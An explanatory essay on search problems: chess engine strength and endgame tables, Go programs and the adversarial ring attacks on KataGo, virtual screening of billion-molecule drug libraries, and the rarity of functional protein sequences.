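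Stockfish 18 examines over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. In a minute it examines 3 × 10^10 positions, about one in 10^34 of the legal ones. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million a second in 1997, so most of the progress since then has come from choosing better which positions to examine and judging them more accurately. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 17 could analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 with about the same quality.

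### Engine strength and perfect play

Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, under which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 per cent. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists and Leela Chess Zero 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Leela is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and it uses neural networks to guide a different kind of tree search from Stockfish's. The highest human rating ever is 2882, but humans and engines earn ratings against different opponents, so the numbers are only loosely comparable.

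Nobody knows how far these engines are from perfect play. They are certainly not there yet, since version 19 of Stockfish gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. (A pair is two games from the same opening with colours swapped.)

Some evidence suggests that the remaining gap to perfect play is small. The Computer Chess Index (2026) puts Stockfish 18 ahead of Stockfish 10 by 424 points in fast games but by only 272 in the slowest ones, as would happen if extra time brought both versions closer to perfect play. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) shows the top five engines within 27 points of each other at Chess324, a variant with 324 starting arrangements. But strong engines draw so often that their ratings bunch together however well they play. They also learn from one another, so they could share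 the same errors. Stockfish's developers, for example, train its network on positions scored by Leela.

### Playing without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a neural network could play chess without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters. To play, it scored every legal move and played the one with the highest score.

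It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorising positions does not explain its strength, because only about 1 per cent of the test puzzles began from a position in the training data. However, it still depended on search, because it learned to approximate results that Stockfish had computed in advance using 8,864 days of processor time. When several moves all looked certain to win, it sometimes switched between plans without ever giving checkmate, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

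Later networks do better with much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. It was rated 2374, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's largest model on the same scale, and used about a fiftieth of the computation per move. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained the released version of this network further through self-play without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, but its playing strength hardly changed. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in games.

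They also avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks, since nobody has tested one in games at classical time limits and the ratings depend on the opponents. Their caution seems right. *CHSM8* (2026) rates DeepMind's 136-million-parameter model at 2584 against Stockfish and its largest model at 2505, although the original tests rated the largest model higher.

Search helps every network that researchers have tested with it. In the DeepMind comparison, Leela's policy network was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with 400 steps of search per move. *CHSM8* reports that another network, ChessLFM, gained about 310 rating points from search but took 30 times as long per move. A trained network can replace much of the search, but the strongest engines use both.

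### Endgame tables

When few pieces remain, programs can dispense with estimates. An endgame table gives the exact result of every position with a particular set of pieces, and programs build it backward from the end of the game. For king and rook against king, the program first lists all legal positions and marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then applies two rules:

- A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
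- A position is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

The program repeats the rules until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. If the lone king captures the rook, only two kings are left and the game is drawn. Captures lead to positions in smaller tables, so the program builds those tables first. The number of rounds it takes to mark a position as won gives the length of the win. Wins with king and rook take at most 16 moves.

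This method uses no pruning, so it has to visit every position. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about 100. The position counts in the table are Kirill Kryukov's, and the storage figures are for Ronald de Man's widely used Syzygy tables.

| Pieces, including kings | Legal positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 1 GB, with all smaller endings |
| 6 | 3.8 × 10^12 | 150 GB |
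| 7 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 18 TB |
| 8 | 3.8 × 10^16 | about 2,000 TB, by extrapolation |

Bojun Guo completed the seven-piece Syzygy tables in 2018. They take up about a third of a bit per position because neighbouring positions often have the same result. They also record how far each win is from the next capture or pawn move, so a program can make progress instead of moving aimlessly, as DeepMind's network did. An earlier seven-piece set from Moscow State University records the exact distance to mate and needs 140 TB. In one of its positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to mate.

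No complete set of eight-piece tables exists. Marc Bourzutschky has computed many of the endings, including one without pawns that takes 584 moves to convert into a simpler win. He has also covered endings in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These pawns have only 120 possible placements, compared with 2,256 for two pawns placed independently, and neither can get past the other without a capture, which leads to a position in the seven-piece tables.

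### Winning, playing perfectly and proving the result

A player wins by making better moves than the opponent, even if neither plays perfectly. According to the forum post *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, AlphaZero decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,200-game match but still lost 24 games. The post also argues that an ordinary grandmaster should reliably beat AlphaZero when AlphaZero starts without its queen. Versions of Leela trained for this handicap have since beaten many strong players in fast online games. Leela can win these games because people make mistakes, even though starting without a queen almost certainly loses against perfect play.

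Perfect play means never making a move that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. A perfect player would not necessarily get better results than Stockfish. If chess is a draw, as most experts believe, such a player could choose any of the drawing moves, including ones that give a weak opponent no chance to make a mistake.

The value of a game is the result that perfect play by both sides would give, and proving it sometimes takes no search. Shannon considered a version of chess in which players may pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either. White can therefore always get at least a draw. Nobody has found a similar argument for ordinary chess, which does not allow passing.

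Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The team worked backward to build tables for all 3.9 × 10^13 positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until each line of play reached a position in the tables. The proof had to cover every move by the opponent, but only one good reply to each. The team examined about 10^14 positions, or one in five million of the total.

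Hiroki Takizawa reported in 2023 that Othello is also a draw. Othello has about 10^28 positions, and every move fills one of the board's 64 squares, so no position can repeat during a game. Takizawa used a strong program's estimates to predict which moves would hold the draw, then checked the predictions by exact search. This required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Even if solving each one meant examining ten billion further positions, the proof would have examined only about one in 700 million of Othello's positions.

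If a proof for chess had to examine the same share of positions as the proof for checkers did, it would cover about 10^38 positions and take Stockfish's fastest hardware 6 × 10^21 years. The share might be much smaller, as it was for Othello. However, checkers and Othello have rules that bring games to an end quickly, by forcing captures in checkers and filling the board in Othello, and chess has no such rule.

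A key can be checked quickly, but there is no quick way to prove that an opening move in chess is perfect. However, unlike a nearly correct key, which is useless, a nearly perfect move is almost as useful as a perfect one.

### Chess on larger boards

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n-by-n board, without the fifty-move rule, is complete for exponential time. Any problem solvable in exponential time can therefore be translated efficiently into the question of who wins from some position on a large enough board. Unlike NP-completeness, completeness for exponential time rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption.

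The theorem describes how the work grows with n, so it implies little about ordinary chess. For n = 8 the number of positions is fixed, and a complete table of them would give the result of any position in a single lookup. The proof also relies on arranging hundreds of pieces on enormous boards to simulate a computation, and these arrangements cannot fit on 64 squares. J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that n-by-n checkers is also complete for exponential time, and Schaeffer's team solved the 8-by-8 game in 2007.

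## Go, learned evaluation and its exploitable errors

Alpha-beta pruning and piece counting made chess programs strong but never produced a strong Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

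A Go position is legal if every group has a liberty. Tromp finished his exact count of these positions, about 2.08 × 10^170, on 20 January 2016. The wiki page *John Tromp* prints all 171 digits and notes that the first ten had been known since 2006. Random sampling easily gives a rough estimate, because about 12,000 in a million random boards are legal. To get the exact number, Tromp's program works across the board point by point. It stores only the stones along the edge of the part covered so far, how they connect and which of them still need a liberty. It counts partial boards that match in all these respects together, so it can count 10^170 positions without listing them.

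### Why pruning was not enough

A Go player has about 250 legal moves a turn, compared with about 35 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would look 13 turns ahead in chess if it examined 3 × 10^10 positions, as many as Stockfish examines in a minute, but only eight turns ahead in Go.

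Looking eight turns ahead would still be useful if the program could judge the resulting position, but Go had no rule of thumb as good as counting pieces in chess. In a ladder, for example, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it one move from capture at every turn. A single stone in the group's path, even on the far side of the board, determines whether it escapes, perhaps dozens of turns later.

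From 2006, programs used a sampling method instead, called Monte Carlo tree search. It plays many fast games from a position to the end, where scoring is easy, and averages the results to estimate the position's value. Plaat recalls that this seemed strange to researchers brought up on minimax, because the method deliberately leaves some moves untried. It worked much better in Go than earlier methods, but programs then stalled for years at the level of strong amateurs.

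### AlphaGo's networks and search

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network to guide it. The policy network assigned a probability to every legal move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a strong player had made. The network was right 57 per cent of the time on new positions, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier predictor and 0.4 per cent for a random choice among 250 moves. A copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Without search, this copy won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

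The value network estimated who would win from a given position. When DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions differ by one stone but share the same winner. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. One evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as playing out games with the stronger policy, and took 15,000 times less computation.

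The tree search combines the networks. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the program has not yet evaluated. At every position s on the way, it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took this move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, N(s) is the total for all moves at that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but that few simulations have taken. AlphaGo evaluated each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game, then updated Q for every move on the path. After the search, it played the move that the most simulations had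 taken.

The table shows three moves after 100 simulations, with c = 1 and made-up values. Other moves received the remaining 18 visits.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The next simulation takes B, although A has the better average. If the averages stay the same, A will receive most of the later visits, and the search will not try C until it has run about 11,000 simulations. If the program stops before then, it will not have tested whether the policy was wrong about C.

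### Self-play and the number of positions searched

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Against Fan Hui it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network produces both the move probabilities p and the value v, and the search no longer plays games out to the end. The program plays against itself with 1,600 simulations per move. The share of visits each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than p, because the search has corrected some of the network's mistakes. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

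(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a,

where z is the actual result of the game, plus a small penalty on large weights. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero, which Silver (2018) describes, applied the same approach to chess, shogi and Go.

Each simulation evaluates at most one new position, so 1,600 simulations cannot cover the 62,500 ways to play the next two turns. Over 150 turns, the search evaluates at most 240,000 positions, about one in 10^165 of the legal ones. Training took far more search, about 10^12 simulations across 4.9 million games, assuming 150 turns per game. Search during play also mattered. A larger version of the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with five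 seconds of search.

### Cyclic groups

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another network, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary's tree search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, which did not require access to the network's weights.

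The first adversary won because KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost under the scoring rules for computer Go. A hard-coded restriction on passing stopped this attack. Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary against the restricted program, which produced a different attack. According to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's stones now form a ring, which the adversary eventually captures. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but evaluates it as safe. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

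More search reduces the adversary's win rate but does not remove the error. A visit in the table is one simulation.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the fall from 97 per cent is too large for that. More search probably helps when simulations reach the capture itself, while simulations that stop earlier end in positions the same network misjudges.

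The adversary is a poor player, and amateurs beat it. Training it still took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, but people can copy its method without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the same method against KataGo and four other strong programs.

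### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, and trained new adversaries against each. All results below are for programs using 65,536 visits per move.

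| Defended program | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo reliably beat the earlier adversaries but not the ninth, which had used about a quarter as much computation. All these adversaries attacked rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but KataGo failed to generalise across them.

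KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches. Wu suggested that such networks learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. The third defence tested this idea by using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program lost to the same kind of attack, so Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better.

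Another attack, which did not involve rings, led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition prevented it from recapturing. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell faster than the ring attacks' did as KataGo searched more.

### Positions chosen by an opponent

How much search KataGo needs depends on who chooses the positions. In ordinary games, 4,096 visits per move are more than enough for superhuman play. When the adversary steers the game, KataGo usually loses even with more than 2,000 times as many visits. Results against ordinary opponents hardly reveal the problem. If rings of this kind made KataGo lose one ordinary game in a million, its record would barely change until it met an opponent who could produce them at will. KataGo appeared in 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the error before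 they did.

Logic formulas also have hard cases that are rare in practice. In AES, no key is known to be much easier to find than another, so a search can't rely on most cases being easy.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies the same kind of test to models that predict the next move of a board game. One attacker plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. A baseline opponent plays random legal moves.

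### Repairable defects or an endless supply

A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that KataGo may have only one or two bugs, caused by the way it was trained, which some adversarial training would fix. The commenter also raises the more worrying possibility that there is always another error to exploit.

People can easily judge the ring positions, so nothing about Go itself forces a program to misjudge them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the errors. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same weakness, so it may never lose a ring and never learn that rings are vulnerable. Training against varied opponents might avoid this, as might methods that aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit, such as the one DeepMind used for the board game Stratego.

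Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think training on enough different attacks might protect a program fully. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Faster ways to find failures would help, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, called MADRID, which needs no trained adversary to search for situations where a program fails. Its tests used simulated football rather than Go.

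In the peer-reviewed version of the work, Tseng (2025) argues that Go should have been a favourable case for defence because the programs are far stronger than people, attackers can only make legal moves, and the original attack is simple enough to explain to a novice. All three defences still failed. Since perfect play is out of reach, any practical program will misjudge some positions, and a defence can only make them harder to find. The nine rounds did achieve that. A fresh adversary won 81 per cent of games against the final program at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Because all the attacked programs learned by self-play, these experiments cannot show whether the fault lies in self-play or in neural networks in general. Attacking a superhuman program trained in another way would be a more direct test.

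## Searching drug-like molecules

A Go program can play a game to the end to determine with certainty who won, but medicinal chemists have no test as quick or conclusive. It takes years to learn whether a molecule is safe and has the intended effect in patients, so most of the search relies on cheaper, less accurate tests.

### Estimates of chemical space

Bohacek, McMartin and Guida calculated their 1996 figure without listing molecules. They considered structures of up to 30 carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur atoms, which keeps the molecular weight near 500, a common upper limit for oral drugs. They estimated that such atoms can be assembled, with branches and up to four rings, in about 10^63 ways. Later papers usually quote this as 10^60, or about a hundred options per atom.

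Listing the molecules gives much slower growth. *Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database of drug-like molecules by generative artificial intelligence* describes three databases that list every structure up to a given size, except those with strained rings or unfeasible groups. They contain 26.4 million molecules of up to 11 atoms, 970 million of up to 13 and 166 billion of up to 17, not counting hydrogen. Each extra atom therefore multiplies the count by about four to six, and at that rate there would be 10^19 to 10^21 molecules of up to 30 atoms. Polishchuk, Madzhidov and Varnek got 10^33 by extrapolating from the largest database to about 36 atoms and assuming that growth speeds up in larger molecules, which have more places to branch.

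Other methods widen the range of estimates. *Molpher*, a paper on software for exploring chemical space, lists figures from 3.4 × 10^9, based on the growth of chemical databases, to 10^100. Combining the side groups that chemists already know gives 10^20 to 10^24. The size limit alone can change the estimate by dozens of orders of magnitude, since *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* gives about 10^36 molecules for a weight of 500 and 10^72 for a weight of 1,000. The figure of 10^60 is a rough calculation under one set of rules, and the enumerated databases suggest it is far too high for molecules of 30 atoms.

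### Molecules made to order

Suppliers had just over 12 million molecules in stock in 2021, according to *Evaluating Scalable Supervised Learning for Synthesize-on-Demand Chemical Libraries*. They also sell molecules that nobody has made yet. The Ukrainian supplier Enamine offers 113.7 billion in its October 2026 catalogue, up from 650 million in 2018. These come from 211,806 stocked building blocks and 161 reactions, according to BioSolveIT's *REAL Space*, and synthesis takes three to four weeks and succeeds over 80 per cent of the time. Chemspace (2026), another supplier, advertises trillions of molecules. Even if there are only 10^33 drug-like molecules, Enamine's catalogue covers about one in 10^22 of them.

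Catalogues grow this fast because reactions join parts together, and the numbers of options for each part multiply. *Generation of multimillion chemical space based on the parallel Groebke–Blackburn–Bienaymé reaction* describes a reaction that joins three parts, chosen from 686, 3,927 and 107 options. After excluding unsuitable combinations, the chemists had 271 million molecules from 4,720 parts.

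### A virtual screen of AmpC

In a virtual screen, a computer tests molecules before chemists make any of them. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 13.2 billion Enamine molecules for inhibitors of AmpC, an enzyme bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics.

The screen started from a crystal structure of the enzyme with an inhibitor in its pocket. A docking program placed each molecule in the pocket in many positions and shapes, scored each fit with approximate rules for how atoms attract and repel one another, and kept the best score. AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, so the team docked only the 360 million molecules with a negative charge.

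The cut-off score left 50,165 molecules, about one in 260,000 of the library. The team removed those whose hydrogen-bonding groups had no suitable partner in the pocket and grouped the remaining 46,746 into 6,941 families. They then discarded close relatives of known inhibitors, inspected the predicted fits by eye and ordered 303 molecules. Enamine managed to make 241 of them.

Finally, they measured how much each molecule slowed the enzyme, expressed as an inhibition constant, K_i, a concentration that is lower for stronger inhibitors. Of the 241 molecules, 106 had a K_i below 400 micromolar, 24 had a K_i below 10 micromolar, and the strongest had a K_i of 0.22 micromolar. Many drugs bind a hundred times more tightly than that, so chemists treat such a hit as a starting point and modify it.

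### Docking a small part of the library

Building a three-dimensional model of a molecule and docking it takes about 30 seconds on one processor core. Doing this for all 13.2 billion molecules would take about 12,500 years of processor time, and doing it for the whole Enamine catalogue would take over 100,000 years. Search programs avoid most of this work.

One way to shorten the search is to dock the parts before the whole molecules. With the three-part reaction, a program could dock the 4,720 parts, keep the best tenth of each kind and dock only their combinations, which make up about a thousandth of the library. Testing parts separately saves work as it does with the lock whose dials click, but less reliably, because small parts bind weakly and one that fits well alone may have to move when joined to others. The approach has still worked in practice. In *Virtual fragment screening for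 DNA repair inhibitors in vast chemical space*, researchers docked 14 million fragments to OGG1, an enzyme that repairs DNA. They confirmed four binders in the laboratory and extended one into inhibitors that work at concentrations below one micromolar.

Mailhot and colleagues instead used the fact that similar molecules tend to act alike. Their program, ChemSTEP, describes each molecule by a fingerprint of 1,024 bits that record small arrangements of its atoms. The similarity of two molecules is the number of bits set in both divided by the number set in at least one. ChemSTEP docks a random sample and chooses up to 100 high-scoring molecules that differ as much as possible. It then docks the million molecules most similar to any of them, chooses 100 new high scorers from the results, and repeats.

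After 22 rounds, ChemSTEP had docked 27.5 million molecules, or 0.21 per cent of the library, and found 84 per cent of the 50,165 top scorers. Across 100 runs, finding half of the top scorers took 0.03 per cent of the library on average, while finding 92 per cent took 0.5 per cent, because each success makes the remaining ones rarer. These shares of the library exclude most of the random starting sample, which was another 1 per cent, although a fifth of that sample would have been enough. The test was partly artificial, because uncharged molecules received a bad score without being docked. On eight earlier screens with complete docking scores, it recovered 75 to 92 per cent of the top scorers from 5 per cent of the library.

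Similarity helps find close relatives of a known molecule, but finding more distant ones requires docking. One new inhibitor had a K_i of 0.43 micromolar, and its closest known relative was about a hundred times weaker. The library contained 55,869 molecules that resembled this relative more closely than the new inhibitor did, so a search by similarity alone would almost certainly have missed the inhibitor.

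A trained model can also be used to select which molecules to dock. In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning guided docking screens*, Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues (2025) docked a million random molecules and trained a classifier to recognise the high scorers. They then used the classifier to select molecules from a library of billions, with a statistical method that lets the user set the error rate. One of the molecules they found binds to an adenosine receptor and a dopamine receptor.

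### What larger libraries add

In 2025 Brian Shoichet and John Irwin's laboratories at the University of California, San Francisco, tested whether larger libraries produce better molecules. They docked 1.7 billion molecules to AmpC and compared the results with their earlier screen of 99 million. The table uses figures reported in *Virtual screening. Validated* by the blogger medchemash and adds the 2026 screen.

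| Library | Molecules counted | K_i below 400 micromolar | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 5 | 11.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 1,296 | 290 | 22.4% |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 106 | 44% |

For the 1.7 billion screen, chemists made and tested 1,521 molecules, and the table includes only those that behaved well in the assay and ranked in the top 1 per cent by score. Five hits out of 44 could come from a true hit rate anywhere between 5 and 24 per cent, so the first two rows alone prove little. Comparing 44 molecules from each screen is more convincing, with hit rates of 11.4 and 47.7 per cent. Mailhot and colleagues quote 2, 25 and 37 per cent for the three libraries. These rates differ from the table's because the rate depends heavily on the definition of a hit, but the order is the same.

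Potency improved more slowly. The strongest inhibitor measured 1.3 micromolar in the smallest screen and 0.22 micromolar in the largest, a sixfold gain in potency from a library 133 times the size. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also reports stronger binders among 2.6 billion molecules than among 7 million, though only 34 molecules from the smaller library were tested.

### Learned affinity prediction

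Docking scores correlate only loosely with the strength of binding, or affinity. Free-energy methods are more accurate. They simulate the moving atoms with approximate forces, because exact electronic energies can't feasibly be computed for systems this large. Each prediction takes many hours of GPU time, according to *STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026). *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) reports that Boltz-2, a neural network that predicts both affinity and the shape of a protein with a molecule bound to it, is nearly as accurate as free-energy methods and over 1,000 times faster.

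Pandit and colleagues went further and left out three-dimensional structure. Their model, STORM, combines 15 small networks trained on 1.7 million measured affinities. It was about as accurate as Boltz-2 on three benchmarks and more accurate on a fourth, and it ran over 100,000 times faster. This suggests that learned predictors get much of their accuracy from a molecule's resemblance to others with known affinities, and that modeling the pocket adds less than one might expect.

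Such models depend on the quality of old measurements. Genesis Molecular AI's *RUBY* (2026) reports that the company audited 5.9 million data points from public databases and removed or withheld 8.4 per cent of them. In one case, two databases had assigned 885 inhibitors of the protein FLAP to an unrelated enzyme, flap endonuclease 1. The company reports that its RUBY model, trained partly on the cleaned data, was better at ranking active molecules near the top of a list than every method it was compared with. The test covered 9,364 molecules from seven earlier screens, 1,008 of them active. RUBY also led on eight assays from the company's current drug projects. These are the developer's own results, and Boltz-2 has had more outside scrutiny.

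*Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* reports a correlation of about 0.81 between Boltz-2's predictions and experiment for one family of enzymes. The typical error was 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, or about a factor of six, and the model underestimated strong binding and overestimated weak binding. *Efficient Discovery of Potent AKR1B10 Inhibitors Using Co-folding Model Boltz‑2* found the model good at picking out active molecules but poor at ranking them, partly because the study had tested only molecules with high scores.

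### Activity cliffs and false high scores

Chemists call a pair of molecules with nearly the same structure but very different potency an activity cliff. In 2012, William Jorgensen's group at Yale examined more than 2,000 published cases in which chemists had added a single methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens. Potency rose at least tenfold in 8 per cent of them and a hundredfold in about one in 200. Similar molecules therefore usually have similar potency, but a search by similarity cannot predict the occasional large jumps.

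Averaging over neighbours makes these jumps look smaller. STORM has an optional step that moves each molecule's predicted affinity 10 per cent of the way towards the average for its five most similar molecules, and does this three times. If a molecule's predicted affinity is a hundred times stronger than its neighbours' and theirs stay fixed, this step makes it about 3.5 times weaker. Mailhot and colleagues do not know how well ChemSTEP would work where cliffs are common.

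Larger libraries make scoring errors more damaging. Suppose one molecule in ten million gets an excellent score by mistake. A library of 99 million molecules contains about ten of these, and a library of 13.2 billion contains about 1,300. A chemist who orders the 100 best-scoring molecules from the larger library could receive only molecules that were scored incorrectly. The screen selects for errors in the scoring rule, much as the adversary steered KataGo into positions it evaluated incorrectly.

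In real screens, Mailhot and colleagues usually start to see such false scores in the top millionth of a library, which is the best 13,000 of 13.2 billion molecules. They therefore set a lower cut-off and choose from a wider group. Checking high scorers with a second method also helps, because a molecule that scores well because of a flaw in one scoring rule is less likely to do well under another.

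### Drugs in the body

To work as a drug, a molecule that binds its target must also dissolve, reach the right tissue, last long enough and avoid acting on other proteins. The antihistamine terfenadine passed its trials and went on sale in the 1980s. It left the US market in 1998 because it could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who took it with certain other medicines. These medicines stopped the liver from converting terfenadine into fexofenadine, which differs only in having an acid group in place of one methyl group. Fexofenadine treats allergies just as well, hardly affects the heart and is now a common drug.

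The trade association BIO estimated from trials between 2011 and 2020 that a drug entering human tests has a 7.9 per cent chance of US approval, and that reaching approval takes about ten and a half years on average.

### Many answers and slow tests

Molecules that bind a given protein are not especially rare. *G protein-coupled receptors* reports an estimate, based on a screen of 138 million molecules against the dopamine receptor D4, that one in 873 would bind at one micromolar or better. The library would then contain about 158,000 such molecules, and a blind search would find one after 873 tests on average. D4 is a favourable target, and binding alone does not make a molecule a drug, so the proportion of acceptable drugs is much smaller. Even so, a drug search should have more than one acceptable answer, unlike a key search.

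Testing is much slower than for keys, however, and the tests for a drug take longer as they become more informative.

| Test | Time per molecule | Molecules in the 2026 AmpC search |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two fingerprints | Half a microsecond | 13.2 billion |
| Docking | 30 seconds | 27.5 million in the guided search |
| Synthesis, then assay | Three to four weeks for synthesis | 241 |
| Human trials and approval | About ten years | None |

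A thousandfold larger catalogue would leave the last two rows almost unchanged, since chemists would still make a few hundred molecules and take very few into trials. More accurate predictions would help more, because fewer of those molecules would fail. Models can learn binding from millions of measurements, including 5.4 million released by Genesis Molecular AI, but there are far fewer examples of success in people. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* lists only 1,387 marketed drugs.

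## Searching protein sequences

Insulin, antibody drugs and the stain-removing enzymes in washing powder are all proteins. Proteins are easier to make to order than most small molecules. A designer chooses a sequence of amino acids, a supplier synthesises the matching gene, and cells use the gene to make the protein. Each position in the sequence can hold any of 20 standard amino acids, so the nominal size of the search for a chain of 100 is 20^100, or about 1.3 × 10^130.

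This count doesn't measure the task, because more than one sequence is acceptable. Very different sequences can take up the same three-dimensional shape, or fold, and different folds can do the same job. For example, bacteria destroy penicillin with beta-lactamase enzymes, and *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), a post on the evolution blog Panda's Thumb, notes that one family of these enzymes is unrelated to the family that includes the common enzyme TEM-1.

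Even a single fold can have an enormous number of acceptable sequences. Experiments on chorismate mutase, an enzyme of 93 residues, suggest that about one sequence in 10^24 would work, so a blind search would take about 10^24 tests. There are about 10^121 sequences of that length, so about 10^97 of them would work.

### How rare functional proteins are

Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak directly measured how rare functional proteins are in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001). They made 6 trillion proteins, each with 80 random amino acids, and attached each protein to the RNA molecule that encoded it. They then selected the proteins that stuck to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The RNA let them copy the selected proteins and repeat the selection. They ended up with four ATP-binding proteins that no known organism makes, according to Brem (2001) in *Searching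 sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*.

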